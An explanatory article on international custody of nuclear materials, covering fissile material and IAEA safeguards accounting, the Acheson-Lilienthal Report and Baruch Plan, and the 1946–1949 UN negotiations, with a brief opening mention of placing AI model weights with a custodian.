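# International custody of nuclear materials, from the Baruch Plan to the IAEA fuel bank, and what it implies for AI model weights

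## What does international custody of nuclear material mean?

International custody of nuclear material means that a party other than the user physically holds uranium or plutonium, under agreed rules on access and release. It is meant to keep material that could go into nuclear weapons away from governments that might build them, while still supplying reactors with fuel. The idea dates from 1946, when the United States proposed an international authority that would own the world's dangerous nuclear materials. That plan failed, and most later ones stalled. A few narrow schemes went ahead, including a uranium reserve in Kazakhstan owned by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence borrow the idea and would place the weights of powerful AI models, the numbers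 learned in training, with a custodian.

### Fissile material and how states obtain it

Every nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Such material is called fissile. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists uranium-235 and plutonium-239 among the fissile isotopes (variants of an element that differ in their number of neutrons). Both are scarce in nature. Mined uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 and about 99.3% uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Plutonium occurs naturally only in traces.

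Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to use their slight difference in mass to separate them, usually by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and ordinary power reactors run on LEU of up to about 5%. Uranium with 20% or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons typically use HEU of about 90%.

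Those percentages are a poor guide to how far apart the grades are. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, it must remove about 860 uranium-238 atoms to reach 5%, leaving 140 atoms in all. It must remove only another 105 to reach 20%, and about 27 more to reach 90%. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, so the calculation is idealised, but it explains why even a stock of reactor fuel worries inspectors, since most of the uranium-238 has already been removed.

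Plutonium is produced in reactors when uranium-238 in the fuel captures a neutron and then decays in two steps into plutonium-239. The used fuel contains this plutonium mixed with intensely radioactive waste, and a state that wants the plutonium must extract it chemically, a process called reprocessing. The separated plutonium can be used as reactor fuel or in weapons.

Both routes require large, specialised industrial plants, which is the main reason obtaining the material is considered the hardest step towards a bomb. To plan for the steps that follow, the IAEA estimates a "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. It is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or HEU already in metal form, and 3 to 12 months for LEU, which needs further enrichment first. These estimates assume that the necessary workshops exist and that the state has rehearsed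 the process with substitute materials and built and tested every non-nuclear component. They exclude transport and final assembly, and they do not prove that designing a weapon is easy. Still, a state that has quietly prepared everything else may be days away from a weapon once it has the metal, so outsiders who want to stop it should focus on the material.

### Significant quantities

The IAEA judges how much nuclear material is dangerous using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This amount includes an allowance for what a weapon-maker would lose in processing.

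| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a compound or mixture; 1–3 months in used fuel |
| HEU | 25 kg of contained uranium-235 | The same ranges |
| LEU | 75 kg of contained uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The uranium figures refer to the uranium-235 in the material, so the total weight depends on the enrichment. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 is about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment but 125 kg at 20%. For reactor fuel at 5%, one significant quantity is 1,500 kg of uranium.

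The IAEA uses the significant quantity to set how often it inspects, so that a state could not remove that much material between visits. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, rejects the common descriptions of it as the amount in one bomb or the least a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore calculates that if the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at a cost its member states would fight over. Under the current figure, a state could divert less than 8 kg of plutonium, stay below the agency's threshold and perhaps still have enough for a weapon, which Moore calls an arguable "hole" in the system. A custody scheme should therefore treat 8 kg and 25 kg as planning units, because leaving a state with slightly less than one of them does not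 rule out a weapon.

### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The IAEA began work in 1957. Its Statute directs it to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help does not serve military ends. Its inspections reached most of the world through the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) keep their weapons, but they must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III obliges them to accept IAEA inspection of all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In exchange, Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to research, produce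 and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, on condition that they keep the promise not to build weapons (treaty text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs).

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. A government that wants its own enrichment plant can cite the word "production", while its critics can cite the condition the article attaches. This dispute arises under any scheme in which some states would give up nuclear material or do without the plants that make it, especially if other states keep theirs.

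Article X of the treaty also allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A state that left would still have whatever uranium and plutonium it had built up as a member. In September 2026, Iranian lawmakers were pressing for a withdrawal bill (John, 2026, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*). By late November such bills were on the parliament's register but not yet law, according to Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine *Profil*. In May the treaty's review conference had ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure largely to a sentence about Iran.

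### How safeguards work

The inspections that the NPT requires are part of the IAEA's safeguards, which use accounting and inspection to detect the diversion of material that states continue to own and hold. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Most states accept them on everything nuclear they have in peaceful use. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, accept them only on specified items. The five nuclear-weapon states offer a list of facilities from which the IAEA selects some to inspect, and they may withdraw material from safeguards under the terms of their agreements.

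The core of the method is bookkeeping. A plant operator divides the site into areas, records everything that enters and leaves each one, and from time to time stops to measure what is physically there. Inspectors check the records and make measurements of their own. The sum they care about is the material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel begins the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 410 kg. According to its books, 110 kg should remain. The staff measure 108 kg, so the material unaccounted for is 2 kg.

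Whether 2 kg is alarming depends on the form of the material. If the plant held only sealed, numbered containers, the figure should be zero, and anything else would suggest a mistake or theft. A plant that handles powders and liquids never gets exactly zero, because some material clings to pipes and filters and every instrument has some error. For plutonium fuel plants, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 0.5% when an operator closes the balance. That is 2 kg for the 400 kg that passed through, so the result is unremarkable. If someone stole 8 kg, the figure would rise to around four standard deviations, and inspectors would demand an explanation.

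At a plant ten times larger, the standard deviation grows to 20 kg, and the loss of a full significant quantity cannot be distinguished from measurement error. At a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, where the expected error is about 1%, the same throughput gives a standard deviation of 40 kg. A state could also remove a little material at a time over the year, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion.

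Inspectors can partly make up for the limits of material accounting by asking for balances at shorter intervals and by adding seals and cameras, which Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* presents as a complement to accounting. Even so, a storehouse of sealed containers is much easier to verify than a working plant, because inspectors can count the containers and check the seals. This is a practical reason to move surplus material out of processing plants and into stores, whoever runs them.

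Even perfect accounting would only detect a diversion. The IAEA promises credible rather than absolute assurance, and relies on the fear of early discovery to deter states. Stieff Research and Development's *The International Atomic Energy Agency and International Safeguards*, a 1977 study for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that the agency has no police powers and cannot prevent a state from diverting material. If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who informs the IAEA's Board of Governors. The Board can suspend assistance, call for the return of material that the agency or its members supplied, and refer the case to the UN Security Council, but the suspected state keeps the material in the meantime.

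### Title, custody and supply assurance

Custody is meant to close that gap, but people use the word loosely for several different arrangements. Title is legal ownership, while custody is physical control. Different parties can hold them, as when a bank stores a customer's gold. If an international body has only title to uranium in a national plant and the government there seizes the uranium, the body is left with just a legal claim. A state can also deposit plutonium with a custodian and still own it.

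The IAEA's Statute already provides for this sort of custody. Article XII lets the agency require states in its projects to deposit with it any plutonium or other special material beyond what they need for approved uses, to prevent stockpiling. Stieff Research and Development noted that twenty years after the clause took effect, nobody had used it. Safeguards had become routine by then, which suggests that governments accept inspectors much more readily than they give up possession of their material.

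A supply assurance, by contrast, is a promise or a reserve that guarantees reactor fuel to a country that loses its normal supply. It is meant to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants. It need not require them to give up any nuclear material, so a country can benefit from one and still hold a large stock of its own.

Custody schemes differ in who owns the material, who holds it, whose territory it is on, who decides on its release, and what the former holder receives. The four arrangements, in their pure forms, are as follows.

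| | Safeguards only | Transfer of title only | Custody only | Supply reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | The state or its companies | The international body | The depositing state | The reserve's sponsor |
| Who holds it? | The plant operator | The plant operator | The custodian | A storage operator |
| On whose soil? | The state's own | The state's own | The depositor's or a host state's | A host state's |
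| Who decides on release? | The state; inspectors only check | The new owner in law, the state in practice | The custodian, under a release rule | The sponsor, under a release rule |
| What does the former holder receive? | Nothing, since it gives nothing up | Payment or a right of use | A right to reclaim material for agreed uses | There is no former holder; buyers get fuel in a crisis |

Actual schemes mix these columns. The reserve in Kazakhstan, for instance, combines international title with a supply assurance. Where the material is held also matters, because a custodian has no soldiers, and its staff and locks are on the territory of a host state that does.

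The rule for releasing material matters at least as much. If a depositor can take its plutonium back on demand, custody adds little to safeguards beyond a public request and some delay. Judging by the conversion times above, the rest of the world would then have days or weeks to respond. If the custodian can refuse, custody offers real protection, but the depositor has to trust an outside body with fuel it may one day need, and it will want something substantial in return.

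## What did the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan propose?

The first American proposals, made in 1946, went much further than custody. One international authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make dangerous amounts of fissile material. Governments and companies would keep only the parts of nuclear energy that could not easily lead to a bomb. Five advisers to the State Department worked out the idea in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a changed version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. It differed mainly in what should happen to a state that broke the rules.

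The UN created an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and the US government needed a position to take there. Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the job to a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, which passed the technical work to a board of consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the board. Its best-known scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and the other three members were executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Lilienthal, Oppenheimer, Barnard and colleagues, 1946) described its scheme as a foundation on which others could build. The State Department published it as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) and offered it as a basis for public discussion, not as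 policy.

### The case against relying on inspection

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* starts from the fact that uranium is the only substance found in any quantity in nature that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, which is somewhat more abundant, can yield a bomb material, but only with the help of a fairly large amount of uranium. The consultants concluded that absolute control of uranium would be enough, and they included thorium to cover any uranium that leaked out. They also believed that rich ores form only under special geological conditions, which would limit the area surveyors had to search. They asked only that these assumptions hold for a decade or two. The physics has held up, but the geological assumption failed sooner than that. By the 1950s uranium had turned out to be more abundant than people had thought, and Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, notes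 that this made control of the mines unworkable.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected the obvious way to control uranium, which was to let nations mine and process it, forbid bombs, and send inspectors. The consultants began with that policy but gave it up because peaceful and military programmes follow the same steps for most of the way. An inspector who saw plutonium coming out of a national reactor could not call it a violation, because the treaty would permit it, and would have to judge what the government intended to do with the plutonium later. Every stage from raw material to weapon would need some control, and no single checkpoint would be reliable enough by itself. One estimate put the need at 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, the type of enrichment plant then in use. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked.

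The consultants gave even more weight to the human problems. They thought able physicists would not want a career of auditing other people's work, and that without them the inspectors would fail to recognise new processes. Foreigners with legal immunities asking questions in factories would cause resentment, in America as much as anywhere. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a strong reason to start a secret programme. The consultants considered this rivalry the main defect of inspection and thought better instruments could not fix it.

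The Acheson-Lilienthal Report overstated part of its case against relying on inspections. Most governments now tolerate the IAEA's safeguards, which are roughly the system the report rejected. The report's technical objections were closer to the truth, since accounting at a large plutonium plant still cannot rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

### Why ownership was supposed to work better

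*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would carry out the dangerous work itself. Only the Authority could mine uranium or run reactors that make plutonium, so a state's own mine or reactor of this kind would be a violation from the day it opened, whatever its purpose. The report called this a "red light". Inspectors would look for prohibited facilities, which is far easier than detecting the misuse of permitted ones.

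Ownership by the Authority would make a hidden mine an unambiguous violation once it was discovered, but someone would still have to find it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* relied partly on scale, arguing that nobody could conceal a whole programme from mine to bomb. The consultants also wanted the Authority's geologists to be able to return to any region. For a suspect factory or laboratory, they suggested that the Authority take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the state to grant access. They admitted that this raised many questions, and an obvious one is what would happen if the state refused.

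Unlike the IAEA, the Authority would also have to develop nuclear technology itself. It would design reactors, look for ore and study atomic explosives, partly to attract good scientists and partly because an agency that only policed the field would soon stop understanding it. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report warned that enrichment plants would not necessarily have to be as large or use as much power as those at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Centrifuges later made enrichment possible with far less space and electricity.

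### "Dangerous" and "safe" activities

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the Authority run only dangerous activities. The consultants thought a total monopoly would be hard to live under and would bring back some of the suspicion and deceit they hoped to avoid. The report called an activity dangerous if it solved, or with small alterations could solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium of suitable quality, and turning that into a weapon.

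By this test the dangerous activities were:

- prospecting for uranium, mining it and refining it, and to a lesser extent the same work on thorium;
- enrichment by any method then known;
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it;
- research on atomic explosives.

The Authority would own or lease uranium and thorium deposits and operate all the mines. It would also own the refineries, stockpiles, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors.

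Nations and private firms could do the rest. Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science was the clearest safe case. Small research reactors also qualified, because their fuel was too small in quantity and too low in quality to matter for bombs. Power reactors were a marginal case, acceptable if they burned specially treated fuel, contained no uranium or thorium from which to breed more, and had some supervision. The Authority would license these reactors and lease them their fuel. It would therefore still own the material while a national operator held it, and the lease would allow its staff to enter the site.

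Under this division, the Authority would still run a very large business. Safe power reactors needed fuel that only dangerous reactors could make, and making it also produced usable energy. The consultants estimated that dangerous reactors would supply about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from safe ones, so an international body would generate roughly half of the world's nuclear power. It might hand over the electricity at the plant and leave distribution to the host country. The consultants left prices, and compensation for those who lost their ore, to later negotiation.

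### Denaturing and the scientists' correction

The specially treated fuel was "denatured", meaning it was mixed with another isotope of the same element that made it unsuitable for explosives but left it usable as fuel. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two isotopes, so a state would need something like an enrichment plant to remove the denaturant. For uranium-235 the denaturant is uranium-238, and the mixture is now called low-enriched uranium.

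The consultants estimated that a state diverting the fuel of one safe power reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. It would have to shut the reactor down, remove the radioactive waste from the fuel, separate out the denaturant and build weapons plants.

Secrecy kept the consultants from publishing the technical details, and some of the public thought denaturing was a complete remedy. To correct this, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, gathered a group of its leading scientists. Their statement, in the State Department's press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), came out on 9 April. Its twelve signatories included Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, another of the five consultants. They wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety, and that the report had never claimed it could. Some denatured materials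 could still be used to make a bomb, though a much weaker one. A state would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If it already had the plants, it would need only some months.

The second estimate matters more because denaturing delays a bomb by a year or more only if nobody has a hidden enrichment plant. The method therefore depends on the Authority's monopoly over enrichment and cannot replace it. Denaturing also works better for uranium than for plutonium. Dilution with uranium-238 keeps ordinary reactor fuel out of bombs until someone enriches it further, so Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, was too severe on uranium in judging that denaturing was still undemonstrated in practice. The judgment is fair for plutonium, since the IAEA's threshold is no higher for plutonium in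 used fuel than for plutonium metal.

### Strategic balance and the meaning of a seizure

The Authority's plants would have to be located in some country, and in 1946 the plants that mattered were all in the United States: Hanford for plutonium, Oak Ridge for uranium-235 and Los Alamos for weapons. Other governments could either trust American intentions or start secret programmes. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed that the Authority's charter include a plan to distribute its plants and stockpiles among nations, to keep what it called a strategic balance. Military considerations would decide which countries got the large production reactors, and each host could then choose a site where it needed the power.

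The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend its plants. A United Nations guard might be desirable, but it would be little more than a token against the host state's army. Protection was supposed to come from having similar plants in other countries. If one country seized the plants and materials on its territory, its rivals could seize those on theirs, so it would gain no immediate advantage. The seizure would also give other nations an unmistakable warning. The consultants thought that the state would then need a year or more to produce enough weapons to influence a war, and that other nations could use the time to prepare.

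This is a strange form of security because it moves countries closer to the bomb. To keep any country from gaining an advantage through theft, the Authority would build plants for bomb material in countries that had none. If the system collapsed, each host would inherit a plant. The consultants promised relief from insecurity only to "the major powers". A small country without a plant would be warned of a theft but would have no plant of its own to offset it.

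The estimate of a year's warning also depended on precautions by the Authority, which was to keep its stocks of bomb-usable material as small as sound economics and engineering allowed, and to denature or dilute them where it could. Without those precautions, a prepared state that seized plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal would be only days from having weapon parts.

### The staged transition

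The consultants at first wrote almost nothing about how to move from an American monopoly to international control. Wu recounts that Acheson's committee made them add it. Vannevar Bush, a committee member who had led the government's wartime science effort, pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept large armies, so giving up the atomic monopoly in one step would leave the Soviet side stronger. Groves wanted the stages of the transition to be as explicit as possible. The consultants feared that a schedule would write distrust of other nations into the plan, but they agreed to draft one because otherwise somebody else would have.

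They fixed only one step. The Authority had to gain control of raw materials first, since everything later depended on it. Negotiators would settle when the United States handed over or closed the rest: Oak Ridge and Hanford, Los Alamos, its stocks of fissile material and its bombs. Knowledge would pass across in stages too. Acheson's letter of transmittal for the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) outlined at least four:

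| When | What the United States would disclose |
|---|---|
| While the UN and national legislatures debate the plan | Enough theory to judge whether the plan would work |
| When governments establish the Authority | Most of the remaining science, but no industrial know-how |
| When the Authority is ready to run production plants | The technology and know-how of production |
| When the Authority takes over research on explosives | How to build the bomb |

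The committee estimated that the initial disclosure might save up to one year for a well-equipped country that could otherwise build atomic weapons in five. The consultants considered such a loss of the American lead unavoidable under any scheme of international control, and they expected the lead to shrink greatly within five to twenty years anyway.

Neither the consultants nor Acheson's committee set a date for the end of American bomb-making. Acheson wrote that it had to stop "at some stage" and left the date to the US government. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also required that a country such as the United States remain relatively secure if the plan failed. The American plants would stay where they were during the transition, so a collapse halfway through would leave the United States ahead. Other countries would have to open their territory to surveyors and give up their ore before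 they knew when the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union soon demanded that this order be reversed.

### What Baruch kept and what he changed

Baruch, who was widely trusted in Congress, did not want simply to present somebody else's report, but he kept most of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's plan. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority with "managerial control or ownership" of all atomic activities that might endanger world security. The table compares the two versions.

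| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium deposits | The Authority owns or leases them and runs all mines | The Authority has "dominion"; the form of control varies with the deposit |
| Plants making fissile material in dangerous amounts | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority has complete managerial control |
| The fissile material they make | The Authority owns it | The Authority owns it |
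| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority alone | The Authority alone |
| Location of plants and stocks | Spread among nations | Spread among nations |
| Safe activities | National, under licence, with leased denatured fuel | The same, with a warning that the public overestimates denaturing |
| Punishment of violators | Not covered | Penalties agreed in advance for five offences |
| Veto in the Security Council | Not covered | No veto may protect a violator |
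| American bombs | Production ends at an unspecified stage | Production ends and disposal follows once controls and punishments are in effect |

The word "or" in "managerial control or ownership" loosened the consultants' scheme, since a plant could now remain national property while the Authority's staff ran it. The change to the mines went further. Wu traces it to Fred Searls, a mining engineer on Baruch's team who doubted that anyone could manage all the world's deposits, and to mining executives who lobbied against international ownership. John Hancock, a banker on the team, objected on behalf of private enterprise. The compromise was "dominion". A later American memorandum still gave the Authority absolute ownership of all uranium and thorium produced, so title would pass once the ore was mined. But if a nation may lawfully run a mine, the mine is no longer evidence of a violation, and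 the Authority must again check lawful operations for diversion, which the consultants had designed their scheme to avoid.

Baruch's own contribution was punishment. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties, as immediate and certain as possible, for:

- illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- illegally possessing or separating material fit for one;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
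- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running dangerous projects without a licence or in breach of one.

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all agreed. Baruch asked them to give up this veto only for atomic violations. President Truman told reporters on 20 June that he endorsed all the provisions, according to a transcript at the Truman Library (1946).

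The consultants had deliberately left punishment out of the report. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, explains that they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Wu adds that one consultant thought it presumptuous for technical advisers to weigh in on such a political subject. When Baruch's team met the consultants and Acheson's committee, both groups unanimously opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought sanctions unworkable.

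### A worked example: the seized plant

Suppose the Authority runs a plutonium reactor and an extraction plant in Ruritania, an invented country that, according to Wu, one of the consultants used to illustrate a violation. Ruritanian soldiers then expel the international staff and occupy the site. Under both the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, nobody needs to prove what Ruritania intends. Both estimate that it would need about a year to make bombs, though Baruch added that secret preparation could make the time much shorter.

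Under the consultants' plan, other governments have now been warned, and each decides how to respond. They can take over the Authority's plants on their own soil and start making bombs. They can also attack with conventional weapons, and the consultant who came up with the Ruritania example expected their aircraft to target the seized plant first. The plan doesn't require them to do either. If they go to the Security Council, its usual rules apply, and any of the five permanent members can block action.

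Under Baruch's plan, Ruritania has committed at least two listed offences, by seizing the plant and by interfering with the Authority's work. It commits another once it separates plutonium. The treaty already names the penalties, and no permanent member of the Security Council can veto them, even if that member is Ruritania itself. But Baruch did not say what the treaty's penalties should be or whose forces would carry them out.

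His version would help most if Ruritania were a small state with a powerful protector. It also addressed a real doubt about the consultants' plan. In a *Memorandum of Conversation* from April 1946, Hancock noted that Oppenheimer trusted the American people to act quickly once another country broke the rules. Hancock was not convinced. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming in the 1930s, yet the other countries had not prepared, and he called this "the crux of the issue".

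Removing the veto would change much less if Ruritania were a great power. Acheson made this point in November 1946, in a conversation recorded by Ross, a US delegation adviser, in a *Memorandum of Conversation*. Acheson argued that no sanction is automatic because no authority above states can enforce it. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the world would divide almost at once into two blocs of roughly equal strength, and enforcing the penalty would mean war between them. He dismissed talk of enforcement as "paper talk" and thought Baruch's insistence on it had led the United States into an insoluble problem.

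## Why was the Baruch Plan never adopted?

The Baruch Plan won ten of the twelve votes in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, but the commission could only report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union had insisted on this reporting arrangement in December 1945. In return, according to Wu, it accepted the American demand that the commission proceed by stages. The veto and the stages later became two of the main disputes in the negotiations. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have accepted any plan of this kind and how much the United States contributed to the failure.

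### The negotiations, 1946 to 1949

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech. His proposal, filed by the United Nations as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), would have banned atomic weapons and required governments to destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and a UN committee would work out ways to check compliance. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it would have had to disarm in exchange for promises from other countries.

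Gromyko defended this order in July 1946 by asking why any government should stockpile bombs if all of them agreed that atomic energy should serve only peaceful ends, according to a press report kept by Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. At the end of that month he denied that his plan left punishment to national governments alone. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said the Security Council could also impose sanctions. The Soviet Union could have vetoed those sanctions.

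On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American proposals, as a whole and in their separate parts. The French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to steer the talks towards technical questions, where agreement looked easier. In October a scientific committee that included Soviet members found no technical reason why control should be impossible. The Americans preferred to settle the hard questions first. According to Franklin Lindsay's memorandum of the conversation, Acheson told Baruch's aides in November that they would gain nothing by starting with the easy ones.

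The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) describes Soviet deliberations that autumn, based on cables from Stalin's personal files. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained to Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov that the delegation's "passive defense" made the Soviet Union look opposed to all verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov still attacked the Baruch Plan in the General Assembly as a device for preserving the American monopoly. But on 7 November he asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later.

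Baruch wanted the commission to report by the end of 1946. The commission's first report (United Nations, 1946) records that the Soviet delegate took no part in discussing the draft and that Poland's delegate thought the great powers should agree on principles first. The commission adopted the report at the end of December with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The 85-page report placed the ban on weapons inside a single treaty on control, according to a news story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Baruch then resigned. The Security Council could not agree and sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947.

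The commission produced two more reports. Its second report, in September 1947, changed the custody terms of the American scheme. The international agency would own fissile material only "in the sense of a trust" for all member states, and the treaty would tightly limit its right to dispose of what it owned. The treaty would also fix how plants and stockpiles were distributed among countries, because the majority did not want the agency to decide a question on which world security depended. The report also set out when inspectors would need a warrant. This time the Soviet Union voted against the report.

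The commission admitted in its third report, in May 1948, that the talks had reached a stalemate. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving all three reports. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its resolution was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Assembly suspended the commission's work in November and dissolved it in January 1952.

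### Who would take the first risk?

Each side proposed an order of steps that would have left the other exposed if the treaty had collapsed after the first stage. Under Gromyko's order, the United States would have destroyed its bombs, though not its factories, and the Soviet Union would have revealed nothing. Under Baruch's, international surveyors would have mapped Soviet uranium deposits while the United States still had all its weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a hidden American veto, since Washington could have stopped partway and lost little. The paper quotes a complaint by Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, that the Soviet Union had just two cards to play: American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The United States was asking to learn about both before deciding whether to continue.

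American officials feared the Soviet advantage in troops that Vannevar Bush had pointed out. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure the rest of the world could not arm. The American arsenal was smaller than the country's planners thought. One war plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

Soviet delegates repeatedly asked when the bombs would be eliminated. The majority set no date, answering that this would happen once safeguards gave security to every member. The delegates also disagreed about what destroying a bomb meant. The majority wanted to dismantle the weapons and use their fissile material in reactors. A Soviet amendment called for destroying the weapons but made no provision for the fissile material, which a state could keep and use to build another bomb.

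The two sides did disagree over timing, but nobody tested whether a better timetable would have settled the dispute. In *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* (1948), written as the talks were ending, the sociologist Edward Shils blamed the majority for never drafting a compressed schedule in which the United States would give up its bombs while controls took effect elsewhere. Some evidence suggests that such a schedule would not have been enough. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told Lindsay privately that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without any outside control. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Lindsay concluded that even a halt to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection. This was a single conversation, recorded by an American, but Sobolev had little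 reason to exaggerate his government's unwillingness to compromise.

### Did the veto dispute sink the plan?

Baruch's demand that no country be able to use a veto to protect a violator caused the most visible dispute. The Soviet Union usually faced a hostile majority at the UN and relied on the veto for protection. Several governments friendly to the United States thought Baruch was needlessly stubborn. Canada's delegate, General Andrew McNaughton, pointed out that using force against a great power meant war, whether or not that power had cast a veto. Britain's Alexander Cadogan wondered whether different wording might have won a unanimous vote.

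Baruch offered one refinement, which was to rule out the veto only on punishing violations that the treaty defined in advance. The Security Council would handle unforeseen violations under its usual rules. This did not satisfy the French and Canadians, let alone Gromyko.

The veto is a weak explanation for the plan's failure, though. As Acheson had argued, it would have made little practical difference in a crisis between great powers. Gromyko also conceded that the control agency could take some decisions by majority vote, so a veto need not have blocked routine inspections. Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations, who judged that Baruch's position on the veto let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". If Baruch had given way, they would still have objected to foreign managers and to the order of disarmament.

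The American position did not last long either. In 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee observed that all the great powers would vigorously oppose losing their veto over the use of their own troops.

### Inspection and foreign ownership

Gromyko said that international ownership and management would lead to interference in a country's internal affairs. The Soviet Union had a military reason to worry about this, because secrecy was one of its few defences against a country with atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any form of monitoring could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. They draw on 2020 work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who treat this conflict between transparency and security as a general obstacle to arms control. Shils says Soviet leaders also feared what their citizens might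 learn from foreigners living in the country.

Yet the Soviet refusal was never complete. In February 1947, three months after Stalin approved the proposal for inspection bodies, Gromyko submitted an amendment under which an international body would inspect, supervise and manage existing plants. About two weeks later, presumably on new instructions, he denounced international management as "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", but he continued to support inspection. In June he proposed that inspectors periodically visit declared plants, check their accounts and investigate suspicious cases, and that the agency make recommendations to the Security Council.

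Shils objected that inspectors who normally saw only declared plants, as this proposal envisaged, would have trouble finding grounds to suspect a hidden one. Accounts could not settle the matter either, given their margin of error. Most governments later accepted IAEA safeguards built on much the same basis, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons, whereas the plans of 1946 to 1948 aimed to leave no country with any. In a world without nuclear weapons, a single hidden plant would give its owner a far greater advantage. The majority therefore had good reason to ask for more than Gromyko offered, though this also made its plan harder to accept.

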